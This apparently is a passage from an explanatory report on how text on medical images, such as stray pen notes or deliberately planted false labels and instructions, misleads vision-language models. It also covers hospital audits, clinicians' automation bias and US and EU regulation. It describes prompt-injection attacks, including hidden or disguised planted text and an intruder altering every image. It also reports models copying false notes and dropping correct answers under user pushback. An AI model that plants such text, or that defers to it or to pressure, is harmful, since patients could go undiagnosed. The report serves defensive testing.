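| Clusmann and colleagues, pathology slides | Imitated: false pen notes | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, late 2024 | Accuracy fell from 23–93%, depending on model and task, to 0% | Yes | Prompt to ignore labels: almost no change |
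| Clusmann and colleagues, six types of cancer image | Planted: instruction | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Reka Core, 2024 | Missed lesions rose from 17–41% to 57–92% | Plain and hard-to-see versions | Ethical reminder: helped one model of four |
| Brain MRI study | Planted: false report | Ten VLMs, 2026 | Median false-positive rate rose from 41% to 100% (visible text) or 84% (hidden) | Visible and hidden versions | Defensive prompt: 84% down to 67% for hidden text |
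| Surgical study, video clips | Planted: false status message | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini-high, Qwen 2.5-VL-32B, February 2026 | Accuracy fell from 65–80% to 16–50% | Yes, sometimes disguised | Reasoning in steps: mixed results |
| Güler and colleagues, dermoscopic images | Planted: one false word | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, April 2026 | Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2% | Yes, but easy to overlook | None |
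| Paul and colleagues, phone photos of skin | Planted: false finding | Agents using Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med-7B, published October 2026 | Confident wrong answers rose from 5% to 38–44% | Yes, but faint | Text detector: flagged 83% of altered photos |

The accidental cases are no milder as a group than the deliberate ones. The imitated pen notes reduced accuracy to zero, as low as any planted text did. As with words on everyday photos, whether the marking answers the question seems to matter more than whether it was meant to mislead.

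*MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays with misleading context, supports this. Across ten models, the flip rate was 78.1% for misleading preliminary notes and 61.7% for a misplaced overlay. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer matched what the text suggested 74.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for misleading visual context. A circle that staff put in the wrong place can therefore cause many errors, but those errors are harder to predict than the ones caused by a false note.

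### How often it could happen

The German survey of pen marks allows a rough estimate for pathology. In 10,000 slides like those at the five institutes, 18.1% would have pen marks and two thirds of the marked slides would have readable text, or about 1,205 slides. If 1% of those had false text, the total would be:

10,000 × 0.181 × 0.666 × 0.01 ≈ 12 slides

The 1% is an assumption. At 0.1%, about one slide would carry a false note, and at 5%, about 60 would. Much of the readable text also isn't diagnostic. If only a quarter of it stated a finding, the 12 slides would become three. A false note would harm a patient only if the hospital used a VLM on the slide, the model copied the note, and nobody caught the mistake.

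There is no comparable estimate for attacks. The surgical study acknowledges that little evidence exists about how common they are or what effect they have in practice. None of the studies in the table reports a patient harmed in this way or an attack on a working hospital system. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because a model that copied a false note would be hard to distinguish from one that agreed with the pathologist.

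In December 2024, Clusmann and colleagues described deliberate attacks as hypothetical because no VLM was licensed as a medical device. They considered a pathologist's scribble a far more realistic threat. Accidental markings are probably still the more likely threat, but the lack of a licence is now little reassurance, since people upload medical images to ordinary chatbots anyway. Güler and colleagues list several ways text could end up on these images by accident. For example, a screenshot of a teaching case may still show the diagnosis, or exporting an image from a hospital's archive may add labels.

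An attack could affect many more patients at once than an accidental error. A wrong note normally concerns one patient, while an intruder could alter every image that passes through a compromised system. The intruder wouldn't need to know each diagnosis, because adding the same falsely reassuring text to every image would make little difference to healthy patients but could be dangerous for those with cancer.

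### Whether trusting a label is reasonable

Pathologists' notes are usually right, so a model that relies on them will usually be right too. This is a good reason not to count every copied label as a failure, and a worked example shows the limits of this argument.

Suppose all 1,205 readable notes state one of only two possible diagnoses, and 12 of the notes are wrong. One model copies the note every time. Another ignores the notes and gets 90% of the slides right from the tissue, whether or not the note is correct.

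| | Model that copies the note | Model that uses only the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,193 (99%) | about 1,085 (90%) |
| Disagreements with the note | 0 | about 130 |
| False notes among the disagreements | 0 of 12 | about 11 of 12 |

The copying model is more accurate, but it repeats the note whether the note is true or false, so its output gives the hospital no further evidence that the note is right. The other model makes about ten times as many mistakes, but a pathologist who reviewed the 130 cases where its output differs from the note would find nearly all the false notes.

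Even in those 130 cases, the note would be right about 119 times, or 92%. A careful reader who could give only one answer should therefore usually go with the note, and to that extent the objection is correct. But the copying model doesn't report that the tissue and the note disagree, which a hospital would want to know from a second reader.

Paul and colleagues suggest that agents could get a more independent check from evidence outside the image, such as an earlier human reading, but they didn't test this idea. In pathology, the earlier reading would have to come from someone who hadn't relied on the same note.

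The objection is also much weaker for logos and planted instructions, which aren't findings about the patient.

### Whether doctors are swayed too

Doctors can also give up a correct reading when they receive a wrong suggestion. Most of the evidence concerns advice from software, and researchers call the tendency to accept such advice automation bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

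| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the gap between the columns overstates how much a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy compared with working unaided. The gap is still large, even for the most experienced group.

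*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, compared readings with and without AI. Radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing, depending on how the study presented the AI's results. Their false-positive rate was 51.4% without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The rate without AI was already very high, so these radiologists may have been more cautious than they would be at work.

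A wrong AI suggestion can also change where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and that readers spent less time looking at the cancers.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closest to testing a false marking on an image. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which wrongly marked normal vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks and in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had too few readers to show that experience fully protects anyone, and the mammography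 results suggest that it doesn't.

In real care, electrocardiogram (ECG) machines usually print their own interpretation on the tracing, so the doctor sees a written diagnosis beside the evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs on which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The study shows that a false label can harm patients when the person responsible for checking it accepts it, although no VLM was involved.

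None of these experiments tested a colleague's handwritten note, which doctors might trust more or less than software. Doctors can ask who wrote a note and look at the patient's other slides. But if the note is wrong and a VLM copies it, the doctor sees the mistake twice, first as a colleague's finding and then as the model's apparent confirmation.

### Who could notice or prevent it

Accidental text is usually visible because staff wrote it for other people to read. A doctor who sees it may still believe it, but can compare it with the image. An attacker can make text hard to see or add it only to the copy that goes to the model.

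An attacker could also disguise the text as something familiar. In the surgical study, a false message that looked like an equipment reading lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on ten bleeding clips from 80% to 50%, as much as the undisguised message did. It affected the other three models less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 93% with the disguised message and 77% with the undisguised one. The researchers conclude that having staff watch the screen isn't a sufficient safeguard. That is plausible, but they tested only models, so it's unclear how often a surgical team would notice the message.

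Different people can prevent the deliberate and accidental cases. Cybersecurity can keep intruders away from images, and the surgical study recommends secure connections between the camera system and the model. These measures don't stop a pathologist's wrong note from misleading a model, because the pathologist is supposed to have access to the slide. Preventing that depends on how staff label and scan slides, and on whether developers prepare models for labels.

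Staff can't stop adding markings altogether, because technologists have to label X-rays, as Health Imaging's *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs* points out. Yi and colleagues therefore advise developers to record such labels when they collect images and to consider covering them during training.

A text detector can help in both cases, because it doesn't need to know why the text is there.

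### Whether newer models resist better

A model's improved resistance to false text on one task may not carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted false messages on surgical video better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and it occasionally warned that the text didn't match the video. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, got every skin lesion wrong when the image carried a false word. The lesions were hard to diagnose and the surgical clips were mostly easier, so these results don't show that Gemini became more vulnerable.

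*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two generations of Qwen would change a correct answer about a scan when a simulated user disagreed, with or without a forged prescription as support. Without the forgery, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its correct answer 45.9% of the time, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B did so 77.7% of the time. The forgery raised the older model's rate to 89.6% but lowered the newer model's to 50.9%. The prescription was a document shown in the conversation, which isn't the same as text on a scan, and the comparison used only one script for each condition.

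Detecting a forgery didn't reliably protect the models either. They initially rejected the prescription and kept the correct answer in 915 of 3,232 conversations, but later abandoned that answer in 40% of those. An occasional warning like Gemini's is therefore only a partial safeguard if the user can keep arguing.

The newest general-purpose chatbots in the table are the three that Güler and colleagues tested in April 2026. All three now have successors, and these experiments can't show how the successors would respond.

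To compare generations of a model directly, researchers would run the same images through each one. Clusmann and colleagues have published the images, prompts and answers from their pathology experiment, so other teams could repeat it on current models. But newer models may have seen those files in training, so a fair test would also need unpublished slides.

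## How to audit a system for sensitivity to markings

A hospital can find out how its system will respond to its own staff's markings by running paired tests on local images. It can't learn this from published experiments, because the response depends on the images, the model version and the software between them.

The closest published guidance is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College's Council approved in 2026. (SIIM is the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.) It advises practices to test AI on local data and keep monitoring it, but its sections on testing and monitoring don't mention text or markings. The audit below adds checks for both, using methods from the experiments. The last column of the table shows which parts are a synthesis rather than established practice. There is no evidence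 yet on whether the complete audit would reduce errors in a hospital.

| Step | Taken from guidance or experiments | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample local images | Varied scanners, protocols and image quality (American College of Radiology) | Counting markings by type, site and device |
| 2. Make matched versions | Clean, true, false and neutral versions, each from at least one experiment | Using all of them, plus routine markings, on the same images |
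| 3. Run the whole system | Repeated runs of a complete agent (Paul and colleagues) | Saving each image as the model receives it |
| 4. Report the errors | Results by subgroup (American College of Radiology) | Reporting flips, both kinds of error and warnings together |
| 5. Set limits and repeat | Metrics agreed in advance, stop rules (American College of Radiology) | Limits on flip rates, and retests after scanner or export changes |

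### Counting the markings on local images

The audit team starts with a random sample of the images doctors would send to the system, in the form they would send them, including any screenshots.

The German pathology survey screened at least 100 cases per institute, which is enough to find common markings but not rare ones. A random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of missing a marking that appears on 1% of images (0.99¹⁰⁰). The team can search for extra examples of rare markings afterwards, but should leave them out of the counts. The sample should also cover different scanner manufacturers, models and protocols, as the American College of Radiology advises for any AI that analyses images. This matters for markings because each device prints its own text.

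People should count the markings, since text detectors miss some writing. For each marking, they should record the type, the site, the device, and whether a person or a machine added it. They should also record whether it states or implies a diagnosis and, if so, whether that matches the patient's final diagnosis. The German survey didn't measure whether the diagnoses matched. The final diagnosis should come from a source independent of the marking, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

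### Matched versions of each image

The team then makes several versions of every test image. Each comparison isolates a different cause:

| Version | Compare with | What a change in the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The same clean image, run again | Randomness in the system |
| Neutral text, matched to the false label in size, position and contrast | Clean | Distraction, or covered anatomy |
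| False label | Neutral text | An effect of what the label says |
| True label | Clean | Help from the label that the system wouldn't have on an unmarked image |
| Routine markings, such as arrows, rulers, ink and side markers | Clean | An effect of ordinary practice |

Adding markings to unmarked images is usually better than erasing existing ones, because erasing means guessing what was underneath. Where staff write on skin or glass, they can take one picture before marking it and one after.

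Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, shows that results from erasing lesions can be hard to interpret. After software removed lesions from scans and endoscopy pictures, nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. Two trainee physicians, who could hardly tell the edited images from the originals, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so some of the edits had probably left signs of disease behind. The result is more convincing for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked and the large models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

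If a team has to erase an arrow, it should ask a clinician to check the result and add a control edit, as Gurram did for lesions. A control edit uses the same tool to fill in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image. If the model's answer changes after both edits, the editing may be the cause.

A correctly placed marking can also change answers. In *MC-CXR*, an arrow pointing at the true abnormality flipped 42.4% of the ten models' correct answers on average, compared with 61.7% for an arrow pointing elsewhere. Auditors who tested only misplaced arrows would have attributed the whole 61.7% to the arrows' position. The models also named the right finding in only 8% to 36% of the unmarked X-rays, so some of the correct answers that flipped were probably lucky guesses. An audit is much easier to interpret when the system does well on unmarked images.

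### Why both directions of error need testing

Auditors should add false labels that mark some diseased scans as healthy and some healthy scans as diseased. If every scan is labelled "tumour", a model that only copies the label will have perfect sensitivity.

Testing both directions also shows whether a remedy works. A model can stop reporting lesions that aren't there just by answering "absent" more often or referring more cases to a doctor. Gurram tried 12 changes to a model's training or design and 270 rules for turning its output into a decision. Every apparent gain came from this kind of shift rather than from an improved ability to tell erased lesions from intact ones.

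A low flip rate can be misleading too. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that one model answered "yes" to 2,548 yes-or-no questions whatever the X-ray showed. No marking could change its answers, so its flip rate would be zero. Four other systems did use the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers replaced it with an X-ray that had the opposite label. The audit team can run the same check by swapping in another patient's scan. If the answer stays the same, resistance to markings is weak evidence that the system is safe.

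### Running the system that doctors will use

Test images should go through the same steps as patients' images, including export, resizing, cropping and any search for similar cases. Testing the model alone could give the wrong result, since cropping images before the search made false text more harmful in the skin agent. If the system searches a database, the team should remove the test patients' other images from it. Paul and colleagues split their collection by patient for this reason.

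The team should also save each image as it reaches the model and check whether the text is still legible. Otherwise, a good result could mean either that the model resists false labels or that resizing made them unreadable. If resizing was the reason, a software update that kept more detail would remove that protection without anyone noticing.

The prompt and answer format also need to match real use, because a score from one prompt doesn't carry over to another. The models in *MC-CXR* had to choose one of 12 findings and couldn't decline to answer. In a small additional test, misleading text changed GPT-5.5's answers less often when the prompt addressed possible conflicts.

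Auditors should run each version of an image several times, in a new session each time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Running five versions of 300 images five times each takes 7,500 queries, but the analysis must still treat the sample as 300 images. Wang and colleagues averaged the repeated runs for each question before calculating the uncertainty. If patients have more than one image, the calculation should also group images by patient, as Paul and colleagues did, because two photos of the same mole are likely to produce the same mistake.

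Test images with false diagnoses must never enter a patient's record, so the audit should run in a "sandbox", an environment with no connection to the systems used for care. The American College of Radiology describes testing in this kind of environment.

### What to report

Besides the flip rate, the report should give missed disease and false alarms for every version. It should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal sends the case back to a doctor and a wrong answer may not.

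If the system can warn that text and image disagree, the team should count its warnings on both true and false labels. A system that warned about every label would catch all the false ones, but if 1% of labels were false, 99 of every 100 warnings would be useless and staff would soon ignore them.

An audit needs to break down all of these results by type of marking, disease, device, site and patient group, since a good average can hide a complete failure. Gurram's small model, MedScope-4B, wrongly reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, far fewer than any of the large models. But on a new collection of X-rays, it found none of 48 collapsed lungs. The first stage of its training had included only four images of the condition, and later training made the model more cautious. After retraining with more examples, it found 53 of 100.

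### A worked example with 300 pairs

Suppose a hospital tests a system that looks for fractures on wrist X-rays. It uses one image from each of 300 patients, 150 with a fracture and 150 without, and takes the majority answer from five runs. These are the invented results for the clean and false-label versions:

| | Right with false label | Wrong with false label |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean image | 246 | 24 |
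| Wrong on clean image | 6 | 24 |

Accuracy falls from 270 of 300 (90%) to 252 of 300 (84%), and the flip rate is 24 ÷ 270 = 8.9%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the change. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Here 24 pairs got worse and 6 got better. If the label had no effect, the 30 pairs should split about evenly. The test statistic is:

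(24 − 6)² ÷ (24 + 6) = 324 ÷ 30 = 10.8

The p-value is about 0.001, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 1,000 audits.

With fewer than 20 discordant pairs, the formula becomes unreliable, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to a version called mid-p, which is calculated directly from coin-toss probabilities. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends mid-p over the traditional exact test, which is too cautious. If neutral text made 8 answers worse and 5 better, the mid-p value would be 0.42, which would not clearly show that text by itself was a problem. To test the effect of the label's meaning directly, the team would run the same calculation on the neutral and false-label versions.

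Splitting the results by type of error shows where the danger lies:

| | Clean | False label | Got worse | Got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fractures | 15 of 150 (10%) | 31 of 150 (21%) | 18 | 2 |
| False alarms | 15 of 150 (10%) | 17 of 150 (11%) | 6 | 4 |

The number of missed fractures doubled while false alarms hardly changed. A drop of six points in accuracy doesn't convey that.

McNemar's test can also miss a problem because it only detects a net change. If a ruler made 15 correct answers wrong and corrected 15 others, the statistic would be zero even though 30 diagnoses had changed. The test therefore can't replace the flip rate.

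Small audits can easily miss real effects. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe 40 synthetic photographs of patients, first alone and then beside a chest X-ray that suggested an unrelated disease. With the X-ray, GPT-6 Astra reported nonexistent serious abnormalities in 23 photos, up from 15 (p = 0.02). For Gemini 4 Argon, the number rose from 14 to 18 (p = 0.22). The p-values are consistent with the X-ray adding such errors in nine photos and removing them in one for GPT-6 Astra, and adding them in five and removing them in one for Gemini. Gemini's rise of ten percentage points would matter in a clinic, but 40 pairs weren't enough to distinguish it from chance.

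### What zero flips would mean

If the false label instead flipped none of the answers, the true flip rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is the basis of the rule of three, which says that when an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a drug trial, provided the trial had more than 30 patients.

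If no answers flip across 300 pairs, the upper limit on the flip rate is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. Only answers that were right on the clean image can flip, so if 270 were right, the limit is 1.1%. The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the limits are much higher. If only 50 of the images came from one scanner and none of their answers flipped, the limit for that scanner would be 6%.

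The calculation also covers only images and markings like the ones in the test, so it doesn't apply to a new kind of label or to an attacker who keeps changing the text until something works.

### Setting limits before the test

The American College of Radiology advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before the evaluation, which stops anyone from adjusting the standard to fit the result. It doesn't give limits for flip rates. A hospital could base them on what happens to a patient if the system copies a false label. The limits in this table are invented:

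| What the system does | Likely harm from a missed finding | Highest acceptable rate of newly missed disease | Pairs needed if none flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text for a radiologist who has already read the scan | Extra editing | 5% | 60 |
| Gives a second opinion | A lost chance to catch a mistake | 1% | 300 |
| Chooses which scans a radiologist reads first | Delayed emergency treatment | 0.5% | 600 |
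| Chooses which scans no radiologist reads | Untreated disease | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The last column counts images that show disease and that the system classifies correctly when they have no markings. The counts come from the rule of three, because the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the observed rate, has to fall below the limit. A hospital needs 3,000 such images to show that a system meets the strictest limit. If it can't collect that many, it has good reason not to use the system for the purpose that limit covers.

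In the wrist example, the false label hid 18 of the 135 fractures the system had found, or 13%, so the system would fail every limit in the table. How many patients this affects depends on the inventory. Suppose the hospital takes 50,000 wrist X-rays a year, and 10 of them have a false note denying a fracture that the system would otherwise find. The system would then miss one or two more fractures a year. An intruder who added the same note to every image could make it miss about 600 of the 4,500 fractures it would otherwise find. The hospital may decide to tolerate the first risk and rely on security measures for the second, but it should make that decision explicitly.

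The remedy depends on which markings change the model's answers. If only false labels do, the hospital could mask diagnostic text or show it to the doctor next to the model's answer. If neutral text does too, masking only the diagnoses won't be enough. If arrows or ink do, a text filter won't help, and the hospital may need unmarked images or a different model. Human review works better if the doctor records a reading before seeing the model's answer, because a wrong suggestion can sway even experienced readers.

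Any remedy needs its own audit, including the clean and true-label versions, since masking can also hide a side marker that the model needs.

### When to repeat the audit

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends testing a system offline on a hospital's own data, then running a limited trial before full deployment. The trial may reveal markings that were absent from the first sample.

The hospital should repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt, or the software that prepares the images changes. The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to notify customers before they deploy a new version, and practices to record the version of every AI tool they use. Tracking versions is harder with an ordinary chatbot, because its provider may update the model without changing the product's name. The team can compare the old and new versions on the same images with McNemar's test.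 Keeping those images private prevents a new model from learning the answers in training.

A new scanner also calls for a retest, since it may print different text in a different place. Simulating the new scanner could give an early warning. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered images to imitate a change of scanner and compared the predicted changes in performance with real ones. In one set of tests the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method of altering images. The study tested classifiers, not VLMs, and a simulated scanner won't necessarily reproduce the text that a real one prints, so the hospital still needs to test with real images.

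### Monitoring and logging

The American College of Radiology recommends continuous monitoring after deployment, with regular reports on accuracy, subgroup results and drift (a gradual decline in performance). Practices should log when doctors accept, reject or override the AI's output, and decide in advance who can switch the system off. The college recommends additional oversight for VLMs and other tools outside the US Food and Drug Administration's device rules.

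The American College of Radiology also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and hospitals can see how often the AI and the report disagree. The College says hospitals can filter the results by scanner manufacturer, which could reveal a problem with the text that one company's scanners print on images. The registry covers a dozen or so radiology tasks, including brain haemorrhage and collapsed lung, but the College lists none in pathology or dermatology.

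Checking the model's answers against radiologists' reports is a weak safeguard against false labels, because the registry records a match when a note misleads both the model and the radiologist, or when the radiologist accepts an answer the model copied from the note. A hospital could supplement this check by regularly having a doctor read a small sample of images that contain diagnostic text, with the text covered and the model's answer hidden. It could also track how many incoming images contain text. A sudden rise might come from a new export setting, a new machine or an intruder.

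To let someone reconstruct what happened in each case, the log should include an exact copy of the image the model received, the prompt, the model version, any retrieved cases, the full answer, any warnings, and the doctor's final decision. Because these logs contain patient data, they need the same protection as the medical record.

When staff suspect that a marking misled the system, they should save the image before anyone corrects it and run the model on it several times with and without the marking. If the answer changes consistently, they can search for other images with the same marking, starting with those from the same device and day, and check those patients' diagnoses. If it doesn't change, the marking may still have played a part, particularly if the model has been updated since.

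The American College of Radiology advises practices to review such events in peer-learning meetings, assess whether they need to be reported to the regulator as medical device reports, and keep a written procedure for escalating them. Near misses belong in the same system, because a radiologist who notices a copied label and corrects the report protects only that patient, and the next image from the same machine may have the same label.

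## What regulators require and where the gaps are

Regulators can ask for evidence before a manufacturer may sell diagnostic software, whereas a hospital can only audit a system already offered to it. The United States and the European Union both require manufacturers to show that a device works and is secure. These duties are broad enough to cover misleading text on an image, but none of the rules below appears to require a test for it.

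### United States

The FDA document most relevant to accidental markings still seems to be a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages of advice on AI-enabled devices, from development to use. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources. Even the final version would not be legally binding.

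Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, describes several parts of the guidance that could apply to markings on images. The draft recommends that manufacturers document how they validated performance, and a realistic validation would include images with writing on them. It encourages labelling that explains the device's "limitations", and a tendency to copy text is one. It also covers monitoring after sale, which could catch a problem that starts when hospitals buy a new scanner. Its cybersecurity advice covers inputs altered to deceive a model.

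A statute, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, also covers deliberate attacks. It applies to "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies*, manufacturers need processes that give "reasonable assurance" that "the device and related systems are cybersecure". They must also list the device's software components, including open-source ones. Failing to comply is a prohibited act under the Act.

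A planted instruction fits this wording, but a pathologist's mistaken note doesn't, because it involves no break-in. It is less clear whether the wording covers an intruder altering an X-ray in the hospital's own archive, since the device then receives a valid file from a trusted system, and that archive may not count as one of the manufacturer's "related systems". A reviewer could still ask how the device handles such a file.

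The FDA's final guidance on meeting section 524B, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), came out on 3 February and replaced a version from June 2025. It contains "nonbinding recommendations", which the FDA says cover device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit.

The FDA has also finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. These plans matter because an update can change how a model responds to text. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final version to 18 August 2025.

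### European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to describing the problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The robustness requirement covers errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings, including those arising from its interaction with people. A false note left on a slide arguably counts as such an error. The cybersecurity requirement covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's output, including with inputs designed to make the model err.

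Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the article unchanged but delayed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, all of the Act would have applied by August 2027. The amendment still describes "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as risks that the Act addresses.

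One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A manufacturer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore have no finished standard for what level of robustness to false text is appropriate.

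Until 2028, medical AI has to meet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It requires software to perform reliably for its intended purpose and to be protected against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must also tell users about remaining risks and monitor the device after sale. Most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, manufacturers won't need a separate approval for it, because the European Union's amendment makes the Act's requirements "part of that assessment".

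Older products may be exempt from Article 15. For example, a manufacturer that first sells a certified X-ray tool in July 2028 can keep selling it after August without meeting the AI Act's high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include tools for some public hospitals, have to comply by August 2030 regardless. VLM developers update their models often, so the exemption may not last long.

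Article 15 may also never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would simplify the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes the change in its own proposed amendments. Medical devices would move from Section A of the list to Section B, where most of the AI Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply. Device law would then need its own version of the requirements.

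The July amendment made this move only for machinery. In September, TÜV-Verband warned against doing the same for medical devices in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members test and certify products, so it has an interest in the outcome. Parliament plans to vote on the device revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

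Even if medical devices stay in Section A, the Commission can limit individual requirements, including Article 15, where device law gives an "equivalent or higher level of protection". It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

The table shows where misleading text would fall under each rule. The rules don't name these cases, so the last two columns are an interpretation.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | False note left by staff | Text planted by an attacker |
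|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, not binding | Performance testing, labelling, monitoring | Cybersecurity |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Not covered | Cybersecurity, labelling |
| Section 524B | Law in force | Not covered | Cybersecurity, including monitoring after sale |
| Medical Device Regulation | Law in force, under revision | Performance testing, labelling, monitoring | The same, plus IT security |
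| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies to devices from August 2028 | Performance testing (robustness) | Cybersecurity |

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. If a device missed a cancer because it copied a false note, that could be such an incident, but these duties are general and don't single out text in images. EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, and the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers the Commission's proposal.

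### Whether any VLM has authorisation

In the United States, several companies are seeking permission to sell VLMs or similar models that draft radiology reports, but none appears to have received it yet. They have Breakthrough Device Designations, which give a manufacturer closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

Cognita CXR was the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Hall (2026) in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc's First Read, which received the same designation in June, would draft reports on more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026) in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. First Read shares its underlying architecture with a CT triage tool that the FDA has already cleared,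 according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, but that clearance doesn't cover writing reports.

The FDA has, however, cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as a detection tool that locates suspected abnormalities. It received 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

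| Product | Task | FDA status |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, reported March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, reported June 2026 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detects and locates abnormalities | Cleared, September 2026 |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026; investigational use only |

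A tool cleared for detection can still affect a VLM that drafts reports. If a hospital saved the tool's boxes or labels in the image's pixels, any model that later received the image would receive those markings too.

Companies publish little evidence about markings at this stage. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that its drafts reduced reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged across 14 types of finding. Neither figure shows how often a draft repeats a false label, or whether a radiologist working in half the time would notice. The company also notes that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received authorisation.

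### Chatbots that nobody sells as medical devices

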